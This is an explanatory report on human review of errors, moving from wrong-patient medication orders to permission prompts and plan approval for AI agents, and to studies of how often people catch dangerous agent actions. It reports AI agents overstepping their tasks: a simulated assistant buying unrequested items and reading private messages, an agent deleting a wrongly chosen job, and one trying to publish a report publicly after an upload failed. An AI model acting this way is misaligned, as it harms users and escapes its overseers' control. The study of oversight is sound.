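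Recent trials of AI help for pharmacists mostly test checks of the filled drug rather than the order. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, licensed US pharmacists did 100 mock checks with AI help and 100 without. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw how certain it was. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* used the same kind of task and tracked the pharmacists' eyes as they compared a picture of the filled drug with a reference picture. This check can catch the wrong pill in the bottle, but it can't catch a doctor's order for the wrong drug, because the pictures will match if the pharmacy filled the order correctly.

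An AI that checks pills can be highly accurate and still be wrong in most of its warnings. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* reports that recent models identify pills with more than 98% accuracy, and that dispensing error rates can exceed 1%. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong drug, and the AI is right about 98% of the correct bottles and 98% of the incorrect ones. It would flag 98 of the incorrect bottles and 198 of the 9,900 correct ones. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false, and a pharmacist who had got used to dismissing false warnings could easily dismiss a real one.

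### An order meant for another patient

Suppose a doctor is about to order an antibiotic for Mr Hall, who has pneumonia. A nurse interrupts with a question about Mr Reed, so the doctor opens Reed's record. The doctor then goes back to ordering the antibiotic, but Reed's record is still open.

The order is for a common drug at a normal dose. Reed isn't allergic to it and takes nothing that interacts with it, so the software gives no alert. The pharmacist compares the order with Reed's record and finds no conflict. The nurse scans Reed's wristband, which matches the order. Meanwhile, Hall doesn't get his antibiotic, and nobody sees an alert about that either.

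Every check after the doctor's compares the order with information about Reed, but the evidence of the mistake is in Hall's record and the doctor's memory. If Reed has no infection, a pharmacist who checks why he needs the drug might infer the error. If he does have one, the pharmacist has almost no evidence that the order is wrong. The engineer reviewing the deletion of database 0417 had a similar problem, because the plan was valid and only the choice of customer was wrong.

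Some of these errors are easier to catch because the two patients are very different. Weatherford and colleagues describe a case where a provider confused a newborn, listed as "MC [male child] Jane Doe", with his mother and ordered psychiatric drugs for him. A pharmacist who looked at the patient's age could have seen that something was wrong.

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) measured how often this happens by searching hospital records for a pattern called *retract-and-reorder*. A prescriber places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. The researchers confirmed that 170 of 223 such events (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They did this by telephoning the prescribers soon afterwards, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

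Using this method, Adelman and colleagues estimated that prescribers at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 in every 100,000 orders. According to Columbia University, these errors affected one in 37 inpatients. The earlier estimate, based on voluntary reports, was about nine such orders a year at an average hospital.

The telephone interviews also showed that interruptions caused most of these errors. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, report that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the confirmed errors. Clicking on the name next to the intended one, which researchers had thought was the main cause, accounted for only 10.6%. Making names on a list easier to tell apart would therefore not prevent most of these errors.

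Similar searches can find other kinds of quickly corrected orders. In 2018, prescribers in one large health system placed about 5.5 million medication orders. Spector and colleagues found 20,153 that the prescriber soon cancelled and re-entered with a different dose, 12,353 with a different frequency and 5,556 with a different route. Another 5,764 fit the wrong-patient pattern. Not all of these were errors, because a doctor may change a dose after a new test result.

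The method is a limited measure of review because it counts only errors that prescribers catch themselves, within minutes. If the doctor never notices that the antibiotic went to Reed, the order isn't counted, whether a pharmacist stops it or Reed takes the drug. The total could fall because prescribers make fewer mistakes or because they notice fewer of them. The method also doesn't measure how many wrong-patient orders pharmacists and nurses catch.

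### Identity checks and photographs

The prescriber knows who the order is for, so hospitals have tried to make prescribers confirm the patient's identity. Adelman and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in a randomized trial with 4,028 prescribers and 901,776 ordering sessions. In one group, the system displayed the patient's name, gender and age when the prescriber opened the order screen, and the prescriber clicked once to confirm. In another, the prescriber had to type the patient's initials, gender and age to open the order screen. A third group had no extra check.

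The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Typing the details reduced them by 40% (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). Because these events are so rare, their odds nearly equal their rate, so a 40% reduction in odds means about 40% fewer events.

A likely explanation is that a prescriber can click without reading, but has to read or remember the initials to type them correctly. If the doctor in the example typed Hall's initials while Reed's record was open, the mismatch would expose the mistake. But a doctor who copied Reed's initials from the top of the screen could pass the check and still place the wrong order, which may be one reason most of the errors remained. The check may also have seemed more effective than it was, because the measure relied on prescribers catching their own errors, and those who had just confirmed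 a patient's identity might have been less likely to look again.

These checks also take time. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a study of five emergency departments in New York City, where prescribers had to wait at least 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, but doctors spent 1.5 hours on the check for each error avoided. Because the check prevented only one error in about 1,700 orders, even three seconds per order adds up to almost an hour and a half. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that typing in details took 6.2 seconds per session at an emergency department in the Bronx, and that near misses fell by 35% in eight weeks. Both studies compared results over time without random assignment, so other changes in the departments may have contributed.

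A hospital can instead make the patient easier to recognize, without adding a step. Newborns often have temporary names, so a ward's list might include Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones. Columbia University describes a newborn intensive care unit that added the mother's first name, which turned Babygirl Jackson into Wendysgirl Jackson. After the change, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 36% lower.

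Photographs could have a similar effect for other patients. In 2018, an emergency department in Boston began a campaign to photograph patients at registration and show the picture at the top of their electronic record. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield et al., 2020) examined about 2.6 million orders from before and during the campaign. Retract-and-reorder events were 28% less frequent when the record had a photograph (133 per 100,000 orders, compared with 186 without one). After adjustment for differences between the patients, prescribers and circumstances, the odds of such an event were 43% lower with a photograph (odds ratio 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.61).

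Patients were not randomly assigned to have photographs. The sickest patients were less likely to have one, and prescribers also made fewer wrong-patient errors when ordering for them, which helps explain why the adjustment increased the apparent benefit. The size of the effect also varied with the analysis. Salmasian and colleagues found 35% lower odds when they counted ordering sessions instead of individual orders, and 23% lower odds across the whole hospital. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds with a photograph at a children's hospital system, again without random assignment.

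Because interruptions cause so many of these errors, US guidance used to recommend that prescribers have only one patient's record open at a time. A randomized trial with 3,356 clinicians compared this restriction with a limit of four records. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center, the error rates were almost the same, at 88 and 91 per 100,000 ordering sessions. The trial was a weak test of the restriction, because clinicians who could open four records usually had only one open when they placed an order. The restriction also led some clinicians to take new risks, such as using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally, and Weatherford and colleagues explain that the latest guidance no longer recommends it.

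In *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has since described a study that compared ways of showing photographs. The design appears to match a trial in Montefiore Einstein's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors*, which randomly assigned prescribers to see a photograph at the top of the record, in a pop-up they had to click, in both places or not at all. AHRQ reports that all three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders but doesn't say by how much. The photograph at the top of the record worked about as well as the pop-up, and showing both reduced errors only slightly more, a difference that could have been due to chance.

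## Approving an AI agent's action

A permission prompt is much like the identity check that a prescriber can dismiss with one click. It interrupts other work, and because the action is nearly always harmless, approving it is the quickest way to get back to that work.

### What a prompt shows and what the reader must work out

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a typical approval prompt. Its title is "Bash command", after the program that runs typed commands. Below the title are a plain-language description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a notice that the command requires approval. The user can approve the command, approve it and not be asked again about commands that begin with `npm test`, approve it and switch to an automatic mode, or reject it.

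A command such as `npm test` or `python3 setup.py` runs whatever a script contains, and the agent may have just edited that script. The reviewer therefore has to work out what the command will do in this project, whether that serves the task, and whether they could undo it. Choosing "don't ask again" also approves future commands that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either chosen that option for a shell command or used a mode that skips the prompts.

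A plain-language description helps only if it is accurate. Suppose an agent at the firm from the earlier examples asks to run `terraform apply tfplan`, with the description "Remove Alder's database". If the plan file deletes Birch's database instead, the prompt looks the same as it would for a correct plan. The description may make the mistake harder to catch, because it matches what the engineer hopes to see. If the agent wrote the description, any mistake the agent has made about the customer will appear there too.

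Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about approval prompts and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected. In the survey, 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third checked which file the request named, and a quarter looked mainly at the command or title.

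Most of these people also said they were more careful when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%), or when a request was unexpected (64%). This saves effort, but it depends on the dangerous request looking unusual. If the agent has already run `terraform apply` ten times that afternoon, the eleventh request won't look unusual, even if it is dangerous.

Assistants for the general public often describe an action in everyday words, such as "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip". Users don't have to interpret a command, but they still have to remember what they asked for and decide whether the action was part of it.

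The number of prompts also depends on the product. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted the user about every action that a permission policy covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, they couldn't set permissions at all.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's experiment, published in August 2026, is by far the largest test of whether people catch a dangerous action in a permission prompt. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about how they answered permission prompts.

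Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The experimenters had changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. With so many testers, chance could easily have moved this figure by about two percentage points either way, but not by much more.

Testers' catch rate also fell over a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands with no decline over the session, which suggests the later commands were no harder to recognize.

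Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. The obvious explanation for the difference is that people stop reading after they have approved dozens of harmless requests, but those who reach their fiftieth prompt may also be the ones who work quickly and read little. If the experimenters chose at random when to show the command, the two groups should be similar, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the moment.

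Anthropic doesn't give the size of the later group either, but the averages put an upper limit on it. If catch rates mid-session were between 5% and 17%, the later group included at most (17 − 13.6) / (17 − 5), or about 28%, of the testers. That is roughly 300 people, who would have stopped about 15 commands. Even with a group that large, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The drop from 17% is probably real, but the 5% is much less certain than the overall 13.6%.

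In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at a similar rate, they were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a harmless one by the end of a long session. Nobody can check this without knowing how often the testers rejected harmless prompts.

### What testers with nothing at risk can show

The dangerous command was on the screen in every session, so the failures happened after it was displayed. Some testers may not have read the command, or may have read it without understanding it. Others may have understood it and approved it anyway, because the environment was disposable and they had nothing of their own to lose.

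The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic gives no examples of the commands, so it is hard to judge how much knowledge a tester needed to recognize the danger. The testers' background is also unclear, since the article calls them professional testers and the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". This matters because someone who rarely uses a command line could read a destructive command carefully and still see nothing wrong with it.

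Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment can be reasonable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers might therefore have caught more in their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Subtler mistakes would presumably be harder to catch.

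Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, provide some evidence about developers who do have something at risk. They surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% said they did this often or very often, and 36% said so for access to the internet or other outside services. 64% often approved at least one of the seven types without close review.

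About a third of the developers worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure people or disrupt operations. They said they skipped close review more often than the other developers did for six of the seven types. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve at least one type without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

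Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An engineer could check every line of a generated script and still approve a command that runs it on the wrong database.

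The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own habits, and they can mean different things by "close review." Approving a harmless action at a glance isn't a mistake, and the survey has no record of what the approved actions did. It can't confirm the 13.6%, but it makes that result harder to dismiss as the behavior of people who didn't care.

### Overreach in a simulated day

Yan's experiment, also from August 2026, tested a different kind of prompt on a different group, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a personal assistant through a scripted day in which it sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The instructions compared the job to supervising a new assistant. The study took about 11 minutes on average, including questions before and after the simulated day.

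Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass that nobody had requested. Every participant saw the same plain-language descriptions, but there were three ways of deciding what the assistant could do:

- **Per-action approval.** The 34 people in this group allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** A language model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run automatically and left ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
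- **Standing rules.** The 35 people in this group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

The table shows how often people approved each case of overreach when a prompt asked them about it.

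| Overreach | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
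| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Under per-action approval, participants blocked about 60% of the overreach and let through 94% of the necessary actions. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

The catch rate depends on whether the phone call counts as an error. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport, but many people would be glad it did. Yan counts the call as overreach because it went beyond the task, and treats what the participant would have wanted as a separate question. The catch rate for the other six actions was 68%.

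Five of these six actions had almost the same approval rate, although they ranged from buying a lounge pass to reading private messages. Perhaps about a third of the participants approved nearly everything, but the totals can't show whether the same people approved each action.

Some approvals do look like mistakes, or at least changes of mind. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked. People in the standing-rules group later saw prompts for 56 cases of overreach that they had earlier said should never happen, and they approved 24.

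Reducing the number of prompts didn't clearly help. People in the model-review group answered 10 prompts instead of 18, and were told that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure whether an action fit the request. They still blocked only 54% of the overreach. The six-point difference from per-action approval could be due to chance, and there is no sign that telling people the assistant was unsure made them more suspicious.

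### Why standing rules blocked less

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They blocked 97 of 245 cases of overreach (40%). After adjustment for the actions and their order, this was 20 percentage points lower than under per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It was also about 15 points lower than under model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

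The rules added so little protection mainly because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 cases of overreach back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The "never" rules blocked another 31 cases, and the "allow" rules let 15 through.

This design gave less protection than per-action approval because participants approved 67% of the 199 prompts, compared with 40% under per-action approval. The "ask" rules alone would have made the two designs similar. If participants had approved 40% of the prompts, about 80 would have gone through. With the 15 automatic approvals, that makes 95 out of 245, or 39%, which is almost exactly the per-action rate.

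Part of that increase may be because people with strict views could write a "never" rule, which left more permissive people to answer the prompts. That can't explain the lower overall protection, though, because the total of 97 includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk and treated the prompts as a formality. This can't be tested with Yan's data. Of the 35 people, 19 joined after random assignment had ended, which could also explain the difference from per-action approval, but the difference was slightly larger (25 points) when Yan left them out.

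Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". They didn't know which actions would come up that day, and "ask" must have seemed a cautious choice. In the other categories, a "never" rule would have blocked necessary actions as well as overreach.

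Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so asking them how the review felt wouldn't have revealed which design worked worst. The developers who missed silent defects in an agent's code were also confident.

### Doctors and drafted replies

Unlike both experiments above, a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested experts on decisions in their own field. The participants were 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

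Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. On average, a doctor missed about two-thirds of the errors. One doctor corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error.

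Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, but at least 65% missed each error. So for each of the four drafts, at least four doctors edited the draft without fixing its error. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted these drafts as carefully reviewed.

The two most dangerous errors were omissions. To catch them, the doctor had to notice that the draft didn't respond to evidence in the patient's message. A fluent draft may draw attention to its wording and away from what a good reply would contain. The developers who started from GPT-4's code review may have had the same problem, since they rarely found issues that GPT-4 had missed.

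All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many of these dangers they would have missed if they had written the replies themselves. The catch rate is also based on only four errors, and four different ones could have produced a very different rate. But the doctors clearly thought too highly of the drafts. According to PcMED Project, 90% considered them trustworthy and 75% safe to use.

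### Why the catch rates differ so much

In a study by Hossain and colleagues, 20 of the 80 volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the agent's next action. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions, so their catch rate was 45%.

| Reviewers and what they reviewed | Share of items with an error | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, coding agent's commands | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
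| Doctors, drafted replies | 22% | About 33% | Not applicable, since doctors could edit any draft |
| Volunteers, conventional prompts | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| People outside the software industry, everyday actions | 39% | 60% | 6% |

The largest gap is between the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment and the 60% in Yan's. The two studies differ in at least five ways that could matter.

The base rate of errors may explain the differences in catch rate. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. In Yan's simulated day, the first overreach was the third or sixth action, depending on the order, and half of the afternoon's actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect more. The table fits this explanation loosely, since the lowest catch rate goes with the rarest errors. But the volunteers with conventional prompts had a lower catch rate than Yan's participants,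 even though errors made up a larger share of what the volunteers saw (50% against 39%).

**Number of prompts.** Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one appeared. This difference can explain only a small part of the gap, because the testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

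**Wording.** Yan's participants read short sentences about money, messages and files, while the testers had to recognize a dangerous command. The design of the prompt can make a large difference. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of unsafe actions with the conventional prompt and 24% with the fullest display. But even the conventional prompt had a much higher catch rate than Anthropic's.

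**Kind of error.** People have to know what a command does to recognize that it's dangerous, but they can recognize overreach by comparing an action with what they asked for. This should have made Yan's task easier for people without technical knowledge. But some overreach is welcome, as with the phone call, while hardly anyone would want a clearly dangerous command to run. If Yan had included only actions that almost everyone objects to, the gap might have been even wider.

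Yan's participants had only one task, which was to make decisions about the assistant. The testers were in the middle of a coding session, and each prompt delayed the work they thought mattered. The testers' situation is much closer to how developers use agents. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

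Nobody has isolated any of these five differences as the cause of the gap. The studies also used different people and different errors, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. An experiment could start to separate them by keeping Yan's descriptions and participants but putting a single case of overreach among 50 ordinary actions. If the catch rate stayed near 60%, rare errors and long sessions would become much less plausible explanations.

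Until then, a team's estimate of its risk depends heavily on which study it uses. Suppose its agents produce 20,000 approval prompts a month, and one in 1,000 is for a harmful action. About eight of those 20 harmful actions would go through at Yan's catch rate, and about 17 at Anthropic's. Anthropic's rate is probably safer to plan around for a coding agent whose users answer prompts in the middle of other work.

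## Deciding which actions a person should see

Choosing which actions to show a person affects how well that person reviews them. People may catch a smaller share of dangerous actions when there are many prompts and nearly all of them are harmless, so asking about every action may not be the safest policy.

### Why people miss rare errors

In a visual search experiment, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made targets rarer in a simulated screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

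*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results across many tasks, where miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when only the base rate changed. Experience doesn't prevent this, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards.

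When targets are rare, people can still tell them apart from harmless objects about as well as when targets are common. The main change is that they need more evidence before they report a target, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms.

Demanding more evidence makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose a command contains a suspicious detail that is 50 times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, a command with this detail is 98% likely to be dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, then

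odds of danger = (1/999) × 50 ≈ 0.05

A reviewer who approves every such command will be right about 19 times out of 20, but this is a bad policy if a wrong approval deletes a customer's database.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms.

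These experiments used pictures, but a reviewer needs knowledge as well as attention to recognize a dangerous command. A permission prompt also contains only one action, so there is less to search. When people classify one item at a time, the effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who weren't told whether they were right did not become stricter as targets grew rarer, and sometimes began to count more borderline items as targets. Permission prompts don't tell people whether they were right either, but someone who approves a command and sees the agent carry on without trouble may take this as a sign that they were.

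Dangerous prompts may also be rarer than the targets in most laboratory studies. Caruso and colleagues analyzed experiments with low base rates of 1% to 30%, while Wolfe (2016) estimates in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women. The direction of the effect probably carries over to permission prompts, but its size is unknown.

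### Why people stop reading repeated prompts

Repetition can also reduce attention, whatever the base rate, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to two after three exposures. It also describes brain scans in which activity in visual areas dropped significantly the second time people saw a warning. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) explains that the brain's response to an image weakens as the image repeats.

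A shorter look isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who has read a warning doesn't need 15 seconds to recognize it again. Brain scans also can't show whether a person would approve something harmful. Habituation can also spread, which is more relevant to permission prompts. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people may pay less attention to a warning they have never seen if it looks like familiar notifications. Permission prompts all have the same layout, and only the command changes. After 40 requests to run tests, a person may give a request to delete a database the same two-second glance.

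Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, possibly because those commands were rare or because the testers had grown used to the prompts. Removing prompts for harmless actions should help with both, since errors would make up a larger share of what people see and the prompts would be less repetitive.

### What Claude Code users approve and reject

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

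Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. Depending on whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, either nearly all or about half of the people with a rule have made it far too broad. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

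A product that asks for approval too often may end up with users who see hardly any prompts, because they write rules to skip them. These rules are a poor way to choose which prompts to remove. People tend to write them for commands that keep interrupting them, and a frequent command can also be dangerous.

Users may reject a plan without finding an error in it, so the 39% figure isn't the rate at which they catch errors. They may prefer a different approach, or realize while reading the plan that they left something out of the request. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described planning as a negotiation. One developer would ask the agent why it needed two classes, or why it had arranged the folders in a certain way. Each round of negotiation could count as a rejection, even if every version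 of the plan was safe.

The rejection rate suggests that people respond to plans less automatically than to permission prompts, though, like an approval rate, it can't show how many errors they caught. One reason may be that people see a plan while they are still thinking about the task, before the agent has done work that a rejection would waste.

### Approving a plan or approving each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of approval with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

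The plans for three of the tasks were flawed. The table shows how many of the 127 participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted each one to give a correct result. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when participants couldn't change the plan or the actions.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currencies | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
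| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones. If they had rejected every plan they distrusted, they would have rejected correct plans about as often as flawed ones. Some of their trust in flawed plans was reasonable, because the flawed credit card plan usually worked. But the flawed currency plan always failed, because it put two transactions in one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, and participants had learned this rule in a tutorial.

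Letting people edit the plans helped with the currency task, but only 10% to 13% of them got a correct result. On the three tasks with correct plans, editing made the plans worse on average. For the alarm task, correct results fell from 95% to 75% among participants who couldn't correct the actions, and from 89% to 82% among those who could. A reviewer who can only accept or reject a plan can't introduce a mistake this way, although asking the agent for an unnecessary change could introduce one.

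Checking each action helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could correct its actions, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%, but most still didn't get the right trip.

Neither editing the plan nor correcting the actions clearly improved results across all six tasks. The agent succeeded 54% of the time without intervention, 47% when people could edit only the plan, 53% when they could correct only the actions, and 56% when they could do both. The agent ran on GPT-3.5. Current models would write better plans and make fewer mistakes in carrying them out, so people would have fewer errors to fix, but they could still damage a good plan.

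*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites to compare four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies weren't correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible. Agreeing on a plan may therefore prevent some errors without helping people catch the rest.

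### What a plan cannot show

In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was correct (33%). In about half of these failures, it chose the right action but got a detail wrong. In most of the others, it couldn't produce a valid action. Someone who approved the plan could not have foreseen these errors.

The research institute Data & Society (2026) calls this problem the "goal-plan-execution gap", because errors can arise both when an agent turns a goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into actions. An incident at Anthropic shows how the second kind can happen. A user asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent searched for jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A plan to "find and cancel the user's job" would have looked fine, because the agent hadn't yet chosen which job to delete.

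A plan also may not cover what an agent does when a step fails. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive, but when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped it, but someone who had approved only the original upload wouldn't have known about the change.

Even a complete plan is useful only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several developers judged an agent's finished work largely by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said he looked only at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. Reviewing only the plan saves a lot of reading, but it misses every error the agent makes after planning.

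Plan approval is therefore a good way to settle the goal and the approach, but it shouldn't count as permission for an irreversible step unless the plan names the exact target and the program checks that the command matches it. For example, the plan would need to say "Delete database 0398, which belongs to Alder" rather than "Remove the closed customer's database."

### How practitioners decide

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners which permissions they were more or less willing to grant. Of these, 98% were more willing to allow read-only access, and 81% were more willing when the scope was clearly limited. Sixty-nine percent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67% were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Sixty-two percent would never allow access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give an agent full administrator rights.

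These answers depend on more than whether an action reads or writes. Reading source code usually does no harm, but reading a password can expose it. Deleting a file matters much less if someone can restore it, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control for this. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone.

An agent can also go beyond its task while staying within its permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well.

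A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. This is a problem for products that learn from past decisions. If a tired user approves 20 requests of the same kind without reading them, the product may treat those approvals as a sign that the user wants such requests approved automatically.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues set limits before the agent started, such as a list of things it must never delete, and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, while another read every line of code meant for a larger system.

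Twelve of these 17 developers worked at the same company, and all of them described their own habits. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch. Neither study shows that these habits catch more errors. But practitioners in both made similar distinctions between actions, based on how much harm an action could do, how far that harm could spread and whether the action belonged to the task.

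### The argument that agents push people out of oversight

Showing people fewer actions may make them less able to oversee an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. As an agent takes over more of the work, the person gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the task. They still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they most need the skill and knowledge they have lost. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983.

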